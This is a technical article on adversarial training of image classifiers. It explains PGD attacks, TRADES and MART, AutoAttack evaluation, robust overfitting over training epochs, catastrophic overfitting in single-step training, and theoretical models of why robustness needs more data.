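# Robust overfitting in adversarial training: why adversarially trained networks generalise worse than naturally trained ones

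## What is adversarial training, and in what ways does it generalise worse?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool by including adversarial examples in their training. An adversarial example is an input with small changes chosen to make a network misclassify it, and ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable to such changes. Natural training uses only unaltered data.

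The weakness is severe. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 6.4% under a one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On colour photographs, much smaller changes are enough. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, tested an earlier defence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 95.34% of the unaltered test images correctly, but none when the attacker could change each colour value by about 3% of its range. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, still count adversarial perturbations among the weaknesses of large pre-trained vision networks.

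Adversarial training has held up better than most defences, but networks trained this way generalise worse, meaning that what they learn from the training data carries over less well to new data. "Generalise worse" can refer to at least three different things, and distinguishing them requires some definitions.

An attacker who may change an image completely can always change its class, so attacks are limited to a perturbation budget, written ε. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. Given an input that the network classifies correctly, an adversarial example is a valid input within distance ε of it that the network scores highest for some other class. For images, the distance is most often the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate.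 The common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. Some papers write the same budget as 0.031 or 8.

### The min-max objective

Natural training adjusts the network's weights to make the average loss on the training data small. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. For *n* training examples, in the form that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, use (apart from the averaging), the objective is

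$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where θ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for an input, $y_i$ for its correct class and $\delta_i$ for the perturbation. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is training, on whatever the attack produced.

A linear classifier illustrates both halves. Suppose it has two inputs and weights (2, −1), and predicts the positive class when the weighted sum is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.2) belongs to the positive class, and its weighted sum, or margin, is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 per coordinate lowers the first coordinate, because its weight is positive, and raises the second, because its weight is negative. The input becomes (0.4, 0.3), and the margin falls to 0.5. The drop of 0.3 is the budget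 times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 1). The classifier is still right, and the attacker would need more than 0.26 per coordinate to change its answer. But the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−margin), rises from 0.37 to 0.47, and adversarial training changes the weights to reduce this higher loss.

Changes too faint to see can fool an image classifier because their effects add up in the same way. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates, and the attacker can shift the score slightly through each one. If every weight in a linear classifier had an absolute value of 0.1, a budget of 8/255 per coordinate would let the attacker shift the score by nearly 10.

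In a linear model the worst perturbation follows directly from the signs of the weights. A deep network has no such formula, so the attacker climbs the loss step by step. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name goes uphill here:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss increases for each coordinate. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every coordinate by the same step size α. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then brings the result back within the budget, which for the ℓ∞ norm means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the random starting perturbation moves it to 103, and its gradient is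 positive at every step. The pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection clips to 108. It ends each remaining step at 108.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full size ε, which would find the exact worst case for a linear classifier. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε was large, the networks they trained on FGSM examples overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness against PGD.

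Each round of adversarial training runs PGD on every image in a batch against the current weights, computes the loss on the perturbed images, and updates the weights to lower it. Danskin's theorem justifies the update for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial training loss fell steadily in the 2017 experiments. The repeated attacks make training slow, and Zhang and colleagues put the running time of ordinary adversarial training at more than ten times that of natural training.

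The linear example is also closer to a real network than it looks, because a deep classifier ends in a linear classifier. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, write the network as $f(x)=W\,g(x)$. The function $g$ consists of all the layers except the last and outputs a vector of features. The matrix $W$ has one row of weights per class, and multiplying it by the features gives a score, or logit, for each class. If cats and dogs have similar features, a small change in an image's features can switch its predicted class from one to the other.

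How close two feature vectors lie is usually a matter of angle. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Length drops out: (3, 1) and (6, 2) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 1) and (−1, 3) have a similarity of 0. Averaged over pairs of examples from one class, this gives the intra-class similarity. Inter-class separation is the corresponding notion for different classes, and it is high when their features lie far apart.

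### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and robust error is the remainder. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so the attack must be reported with it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A weak attack misses adversarial examples that a stronger one would find, so every such figure is an upper limit on the network's true robustness.

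In 2017 there was evidence that PGD gave a nearly accurate estimate of a network's robustness. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein later identified two flaws in PGD: its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence approaches 100%. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant raises confidence to that level without changing any of the network's decisions, which leaves PGD with almost no gradient to follow and makes the network look robust when it isn't.

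The replacement loss divides the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the loss. Across 43 networks, replacing cross-entropy with this loss in an otherwise unchanged standard version of PGD lowered the average measured robust accuracy from 54.84% to 50.47%.

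AutoAttack, the test that Croce and Hein built from this work, combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other the new loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Claims that a defence gains two or three points under PGD alone therefore deserve some suspicion.

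### TRADES and MART

Two variants of the basic method serve as baselines in much of the later work. Both change the loss.

Zhang and colleagues began by splitting robust error into two parts. Natural error counts the inputs that the network already gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error counts those that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

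$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image, and *p* is the vector of class probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. The weight β corresponds to 1/λ in the original paper. The attack inside TRADES does not use the label. It searches for the nearby image whose prediction differs most from the prediction on the clean image. The search has to start from a slightly noisy copy, because the divergence is at its minimum at the clean image and the gradient there is zero.

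The weight β controls the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network (ResNet-18), raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

The second method starts from the definition of an adversarial example, which requires the network to classify the original input correctly. During training the network misclassifies some inputs, but ordinary adversarial training perturbs them like any others. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested whether these inputs matter. They took a network that misclassified 13% of its CIFAR-10 training images and retrained it with those images left unperturbed. Robust test accuracy dropped sharply, whereas leaving an equally large set of correctly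 classified images unperturbed made little difference. Adding a KL penalty like that of TRADES to the misclassified images improved robustness more than adding it to the correctly classified ones.

Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training (MART) turns this into a loss:

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

The factor $1-p_y(x)$ is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability on the clean image and large when it does not. An image with a probability of 0.9 for its class gets a tenth of the penalty, and one with 0.2 gets four fifths. There is no hard line between right and wrong, so the weighting can shift smoothly during training. BCE, the boosted cross-entropy, is computed on the adversarial image:

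$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big)=-\log p_y(x')-\log\big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\big)$$

The second term of the boosted loss penalises a high probability on any single wrong class. If the correct class has a probability of 0.5 and one wrong class has 0.4, the boosted loss is 1.20. If five wrong classes have 0.1 each instead, it is 0.80. Plain cross-entropy would be 0.69 in both cases.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

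| Method | Main loss term | Penalty on the difference between clean and adversarial predictions | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 20 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Cross-entropy, adversarial image | None | 84.44% | 47.55% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy, clean image | Equal weight for all images | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| MART | Boosted cross-entropy, adversarial image | More weight on misclassified images | 83.07% | 55.57% |

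These 2020 results do not include an evaluation with AutoAttack, though a separate gradient-free attack did not lower MART's accuracy further. The ranking is more informative than the exact gaps between methods.

### Three failures under one name

All three methods in the table have lower clean accuracy than natural training, and this is the first sense in which adversarial training generalises worse. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues trained the same large architecture (WRN-34-10) naturally and adversarially on CIFAR-10, then tested the networks on the same unaltered images. Natural training gave 95.29% accuracy, standard adversarial training 85.49% and TRADES 84.92%, so the adversarially trained networks made about three times as many mistakes. There is a separate body of theory on why robustness reduces clean accuracy.

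The robust generalisation gap is a network's robust accuracy on the training data minus its robust accuracy on the test data. According to *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022), Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that a network can reach almost 100% robust accuracy on its training set and still do far worse on test data. It is fair to compare the robust gap of an adversarially trained network with the clean gap of a naturally trained one, because each network is then measured on the task it trained for. The naturally trained network may have almost no robust gap, but only because its robust accuracy is close to zero on both sets. For example, a naturally trained network that fits its training images perfectly and scores 95% on the test images has a clean gap of 5 points, while an adversarially trained network with robust accuracies of 100% on training data and 50% on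 test data has a robust gap of 50 points.

Adversarially trained networks also lose robust test accuracy late in training, a decline that Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting. Within a single run, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training data but peaks and then falls on the test data. In their 2020 CIFAR-10 run, robust test error rose from a low of 43.2% to 51.4% at the end of training. The best checkpoint, the saved copy of the network with the highest robust accuracy on held-out data, can therefore be much better than the last one. In natural training, which uses unaltered images, test performance usually keeps improving, or at least does not get worse, long after the training error has become negligible, so practitioners ordinarily train for as long as they can.

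The late fall in robust test accuracy widens the gap between robust training and test accuracy, but the two are distinct. A network can have a large gap from early in training without its robust test accuracy ever falling, and stopping at the best checkpoint removes the late fall but still leaves a robust test error of 43.2%. Wei and colleagues found the late fall much less pronounced at a perturbation budget of 2/255 than at 8/255. Raising β in TRADES improved robust test accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, so whether the network generalised better or worse depends on which accuracy is measured.

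In 2025, Wei and colleagues still described the mechanism behind robust overfitting as an open problem. One proposed explanation for why adversarially trained networks generalise worse is that their features for examples of the same class are too scattered, and those for different classes too close together, for the last layer to tell the classes apart reliably under attack. If so, separating the classes' features more during training should help.

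For poor feature separation to explain the lost clean accuracy, the features of unaltered images would have to be less well separated after adversarial training than after natural training. To explain the robust generalisation gap, features would have to be well separated for attacked training images but not for attacked test images. To explain the late fall, test features would have to be less well separated at the last checkpoint than at the best one. In every case, poor separation would also have to cause the errors, but it could just as well be how those errors appear in the network's features.

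## What happens to test robustness when training continues?

In 2020, Rice and colleagues measured robust overfitting by training networks well past their most robust point and tracking their test error over the epochs (passes through the training data).

Their CIFAR-10 run lasted 200 epochs. During training, they generated attacks using PGD with ten steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150. They ran similar experiments on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they further trained robust networks that other researchers had released.

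| Dataset | Budget (ℓ∞) | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The final errors are averages over the last five epochs. On ImageNet those five results had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, so the rise of 22.8 points is only approximate. Robust error also rose in every experiment with the ℓ2 norm, by 1.2 points on SVHN, 2.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on CIFAR-100. This norm limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of its largest single change.

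Clean accuracy alone may not reveal robust overfitting. In the CIFAR-10 run, clean error fell slightly, from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) has similar results for individual images. The last checkpoint misclassified some test images under a PGD attack that the best checkpoint had classified correctly, but it still got more than 95% of them right without an attack. For these images, smaller perturbations than before were enough to change the network's answer. On ImageNet, however, clean error rose from 37.0% to 50.5%.

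### The role of the learning rate

On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell just after the first drop in the learning rate and then rose, while robust training error kept falling. A plausible explanation is that large updates keep the weights from settling, and smaller ones let the network fit its training data more closely. At first the closer fit also reduces test error, but soon it reduces only training error.

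Overfitting can begin without a drop in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained on SVHN with an initial learning rate of 0.01, robust test error began to rise before any drop. In the ℓ2 version, it rose after the ninth epoch. They suggest that overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it.

If the abruptness of the drop were to blame, a smoother schedule should help. They tried four on CIFAR-10:

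- nine small reductions over 500 epochs
- a linear decline between epochs 100 and 150
- a cosine curve from 0.1 to 0
- a cycle that rises to 0.2 and returns to 0

Robust overfitting appeared with all of these schedules. Smoothing the schedule made the error curve smoother, but none of them had a best checkpoint as good as the one from the abrupt schedule.

Adjusting the abrupt schedule made little difference. With a smaller network (a pre-activation ResNet-18), dropping the learning rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 reduced the lowest robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%. Moving the drop to an earlier epoch raised that error slightly.

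A short run can avoid the fall in test robustness. Rice and colleagues trained for 50 epochs with single-step FGSM and the cyclic schedule, and finished with a robust error of 53.2%, compared with 53.7% for the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. The network underperformed with fewer epochs and overfitted with more, so this is in effect early stopping with the stopping point fixed in advance.

### Early stopping and fair comparisons

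Early stopping means using a checkpoint from before test robustness falls instead of the last one. Doing this changed the ranking of published methods.

Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 for TRADES, and researchers generally regarded this as a substantial improvement on standard adversarial training. Their released code dropped the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped at epoch 76, almost exactly when test robustness peaks. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES on the longer schedule, its robust error rose from 45.0% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end.

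Standard adversarial training with early stopping did at least as well as TRADES, with a robust error one to two points lower when both faced the same attack. With the attack that Zhang and colleagues used, the robust error was 42.3% for standard training and 43.4% for TRADES. With a somewhat stronger version, it was 43.2% and 45.0%. The usual comparison of 43.2% against 43.4% mixes results from the two attacks.

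The stronger attack also gives figures for the end of training, and these show how much the choice of checkpoint matters:

| Method | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% |

Standard training is 1.8 points better at the best checkpoint, and TRADES is 0.8 points better at the last. But comparing TRADES at its best checkpoint with standard training at its last makes TRADES appear 6.4 points better. A fair comparison therefore needs the same stopping rule and the same attack, and it should include both checkpoints. A method that improves only the last checkpoint may offer no benefit over early stopping.

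*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, proposes a method called BETA-AT and compares it with standard training, TRADES and MART at both the best and last checkpoints. BETA-AT is about as robust as the others at the best checkpoint and much more robust at the last, which is useful for anyone who cannot monitor robustness during training.

All the "best" figures from 2020 above come from checkpoints chosen by their test error. This is a flaw because the lowest of 200 test results is partly luck, and a real user has no test labels to choose with. To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set and chose the checkpoint that did best on those. With the smaller network, this checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error.

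A difference of 0.2 points is reassuring, and 1,000 images are enough to detect a peak followed by a fall of several points. They are too few to measure small differences reliably, because the standard error is about 1.6 points when the error is near 47%. Selection on test data also inflates a method's results more when they vary a lot from one epoch to the next.

### Regularisation and augmentation

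Rice and colleagues tested whether any of several standard remedies for overfitting could replace early stopping. They used the smaller network on CIFAR-10 and searched for the best setting of each remedy.

| Remedy | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on a validation set | 46.7% | 46.9% (chosen checkpoint) |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 48.6% | 53.0% |
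| ℓ2 regularisation | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Semi-supervised data | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. The ℓ1 penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values and the ℓ2 penalty to the sum of their squares. A weak penalty left the overfitting in place. A strong one removed the gap between training and test error, but only because the network now did badly on both. (The paper gives the final error with ℓ2 regularisation as 55.2% in its main text and 51.4% in an appendix. Both are well above the result of early stopping.)

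Cutout hides a random square of each training image. Larger squares reduced the overfitting, and 14-pixel squares worked best on images 32 pixels wide, but robust test error still rose late in training. Mixup trains on blends of two images and the same blend of their labels. It prevented some of the overfitting, as robust test error mostly kept falling. But the final network was less robust than an early-stopped one, and its clean error averaged 23.3% instead of 18.2%. Later work had more success when it combined augmentation with weight averaging.

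Semi-supervised training was the exception. It added 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels supplied by an ordinary classifier. The robust test error curve was then roughly flat, with no severe overfitting, but the error still varied over a range of almost 10 points after training had converged. This noise accounts for most of the gap between 40.2% and 47.1%, and the 40.2% is partly luck because it comes from the best epoch. Still, Rice and colleagues judged semi-supervised training the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping alone, and only when the two were combined. Later methods that train on generated images also depend on having more data.

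### Model size and double descent

In deep learning, overfitting is a less reliable sign than usual that a model is too large for its data. As a naturally trained network grows, its test error often falls, rises around the size at which the network can just fit the training data, and then falls again. This pattern, known as double descent, is one reason why very large networks work well.

Longer training also lets a network fit more complicated functions, so the late rise in robust error could be the middle part of a double-descent curve. If so, a large enough network would already be past the peak of that curve, and further training would not raise its robust error.

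Rice and colleagues tested whether double descent explains robust overfitting by training Wide ResNets of increasing width. They did find double descent as the networks grew, with robust test error at the end of training rising up to a width factor of about 5 and then falling. But networks of every size also lost robustness between their best checkpoint and the end of training. Robust error went from 43.2% to 51.4% at a width factor of 10, and from 41.8% to 48.8% at 20, the largest their hardware could handle. Doubling the width therefore improved both results but narrowed the gap only from 8.2 points to 7.0. Model size and training time have separate effects, and double descent over size does not explain the rise in robust error over epochs.

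### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained on single-step attacks can lose their robustness far more suddenly, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes an FGSM training run in which robust accuracy on validation data, measured with ten steps of PGD, fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The network still withstood the FGSM attack used in training, so the training loss did not reveal the drop.

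Single-step training avoids most of the computation that PGD requires, but its one full-size step tests only a single point at the edge of the perturbation budget. Suppose the loss on an image is 0.2 without a perturbation, 3.0 halfway to the edge and 0.1 at the edge. FGSM steps straight to the edge and finds a loss of 0.1, while PGD takes shorter steps and can find the 3.0. A network can therefore achieve a low training loss by reducing the loss at the edge, while remaining vulnerable to smaller perturbations.

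You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, likewise attribute the problem to this coarse search. The fixes they survey vary the step size, start the attack from better points or add penalties to the loss. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the collapse coincides with a growing number of training perturbations that fail to mislead the network. Suppressing these perturbations can prevent the collapse.

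Robust overfitting occurs under the same attack used in training. Robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising, so detecting it requires held-out data. Catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, is a failure against a stronger attack than the one used in training, and running PGD on a batch of training images is enough to detect it.

Preventing the sudden collapse does not prevent the gradual decline in robustness. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM steps of 10/255, the network eventually collapsed. With steps of 7/255 it did not, but robust error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a newer single-step method also avoided the collapse but gradually lost robustness in later epochs. The paper also shows that the collapse occurs with larger images. Standard FGSM training on ImageNet with a budget of 6/255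 left a robust accuracy of 0.08%, slightly below the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

### Where robust overfitting still appears

Most of the 2020 experiments used convolutional networks and budgets of at most 8/255. In 2025, Wei and colleagues measured how far robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell between the best and last checkpoints at budgets from 8/255 to 16/255. It fell from 47.8% to 42.5% at 8/255, from 38.7% to 34.1% at 12/255, and from 31.3% to 28.1% at 16/255. The fall shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.2 as the budget grows, which they explain by the network learning fewer features that several classes share. However, the best accuracy is also lower at larger budgets, and the fall is between 10% and 12% of it at all three.

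Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others, overfit too. Convolutional networks instead slide small filters across the image. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for adversarial training, with Muon, a newer one that balances each weight update across directions. The table gives robust accuracy at the best and last checkpoints.

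| Network | Type | Parameters | SGD, best to last | Muon, best to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Convolutional | 11 million | 45.8% to 41.7% | 43.9% to 43.7% |
| WRN-34-10 | Convolutional | 48 million | 44.1% to 37.2% | 46.7% to 43.8% |
| WRN-34-20 | Convolutional | 193 million | 41.1% to 39.2% | 46.6% to 46.8% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 86 million | 31.0% to 26.2% | 30.4% to 19.9% |
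| ViT-L | Transformer | 303 million | 34.3% to 25.6% | 31.8% to 23.0% |

With SGD, all five networks lost robustness, and the largest transformer lost the most. Clean accuracy rose over the same period, for example from 70.2% to 72.3% in ViT-L. Muon almost eliminated the drop in robustness in two of the convolutional networks but made it much worse in ViT-B, so the choice of optimiser affects the size of the drop but doesn't reliably prevent it.

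A third optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Yan and colleagues tested it on two networks at this budget, and neither lost robustness late in training. WRN-34-10 finished at 46.2%, better than the best SGD checkpoint. ViT-B finished at 28.5%, better than the last SGD checkpoint but worse than the best one, so SGD with early stopping was still the better choice for that transformer.

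*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that overfitting need not harm simplified transformers. Adversarial training can bring both their robust training loss and their robust error on new data close to zero, provided that the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation budget is moderate. The theorem is consistent with the drops in test robustness in ViT-B and ViT-L, which suggest that full-sized transformers trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 do not meet its conditions.

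On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images, the fall was larger still. Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with SGD against a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations. Between the best checkpoint and the last, its robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks fell from 22.2% to 8.4%, and its clean accuracy fell from 56.0% to 51.0%. They tested on only 2,000 images, but the sampling error is about one point, far less than the fall of almost 14 points in robust accuracy. They recommend early stopping based on robust accuracy on a validation set. Many current vision models train on much larger sets of images collected from the web, and these results don't show how robust accuracy would change during training at that scale.

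*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) uses a similar term, "robust generalization overfitting", for a different problem, which is a gap in robust loss between the classes used for tuning and new classes. Such a gap can exist without any fall in robustness over time. The paper studies models that match images with text and adapts them by adversarially training only a short learned prompt. It finds the gap at several learning rates and at training lengths from 50 to 200 epochs.

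## Why does robustness take more data and cost ordinary accuracy?

Two simple data models from 2018 show that adversarial training can fall short regardless of the network. In one model, a learner needs far more examples to become robust than to become accurate. In the other, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. Later theoretical work examines how large a network must be to generalise robustly and what happens when it fits its training data exactly.

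### The Gaussian model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) saw a large robust generalisation gap in their own CIFAR-10 network, which had a robust test accuracy of only 47%. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, they analysed a problem simple enough to solve on paper to find out whether a shortage of data could explain this gap.

There are two equally likely classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Each input is the mean of its class plus independent Gaussian noise:

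$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt d,\qquad \sigma\le c\,d^{1/4}$$

Here *d* is the number of coordinates, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each one, and *c* is a constant. Since the mean vector has length √d, its coordinates have a typical size of 1. In high dimensions the noise can be much larger than 1, so a single coordinate carries very little information about the class.

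One training example (*x*, *y*) is nevertheless enough for clean accuracy. With high probability, the linear classifier with weights *w* = *yx* has a clean error of at most 1%. The weak signals in the coordinates add up to a total proportional to *d*. The main noise term grows like σ²√d, which equals *c*²*d* when σ = *c*d^(1/4), so a small enough *c* keeps the signal larger than the noise in any dimension.

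Suppose *d* is 10,000, every coordinate of the mean is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. On new inputs, the classifier built from one example has an average margin of about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is almost always right. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.25 lowers the margin by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights are mostly noise and their average absolute value is 4.07, so the margin drops by about 10,170. That is slightly more than the average margin, so robust accuracy falls to about half, no better than guessing. On the training example, the margin is about 260,000, so the same attack fails.

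Averaging *yx* over four examples halves the noise in the weights, and the attack then lowers the margin by only about 5,380. The remaining 4,620 is more than three standard deviations above zero, so four examples are enough here. But σ² grows with √d. With a million coordinates and the same *c*, reducing the noise to this level would take 40 examples, while one would still be enough for clean accuracy.

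Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging gives a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, if

$$n\ \ge\ \begin{cases}1 & \text{for } \epsilon\le\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}\\[2pt] c_2\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d & \text{for } \tfrac14 d^{-1/4}\le\epsilon\le\tfrac14\end{cases}$$

They also proved that no other method can do much better. Let the mean vector itself be random, drawn from $\mathcal N(0,I)$, and let σ equal $c_1 d^{1/4}$. For any learning algorithm,

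$$n\le c_2\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{expected robust error}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(1-\tfrac1d\Big)$$

The constants differ between the two results. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of one half, so learning from fewer than this number of examples gives almost no improvement over it.

The proof of the lower bound uses a single perturbation for each class. After *n* examples, a learner has an estimate of the mean vector and some remaining uncertainty. The attacker subtracts this estimate from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Given only the training data, the two classes now have the same distribution, so no rule can separate them. The attack stays within the budget if no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε. With few examples, the coordinates are small, typically of size √(n/(σ²+n)). The largest of the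 *d* coordinates is bigger by a factor of about √(2 log d), which produces the logarithm in the bound.

Some data can be learned robustly without extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 and match the pattern of their class slightly more than half the time. One example again suffices for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a classifier that does this needs only one example to be robust too. A similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of examples a network needed for robust generalisation on images of handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

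Their other experiments varied the training set size. On SVHN, where they had more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. The extra images may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, which measures whether predictions change under perturbation. Checking stability requires no labels, so unlabelled images can improve it. This is consistent with the 2020 experiments on robust overfitting, in which semi-supervised data helped.

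The Gaussian model explains the robust generalisation gap. It does not explain the lost clean accuracy, because a classifier built from the exact mean vector would be both accurate and robust. It also does not explain why robust test accuracy falls late in training. The training set is the same size at epoch 100 and epoch 200, so the need for more data cannot by itself make a network worse between them.

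### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Explaining the loss of clean accuracy needs a different model. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured the loss on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation budgets. Clean accuracy was 92.20% with natural training, and with adversarial training it fell to 89.64% at a budget of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. Mixing unaltered images into each batch at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but cut robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

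Their model has one feature that is usually right and *d* features that are each nearly useless:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

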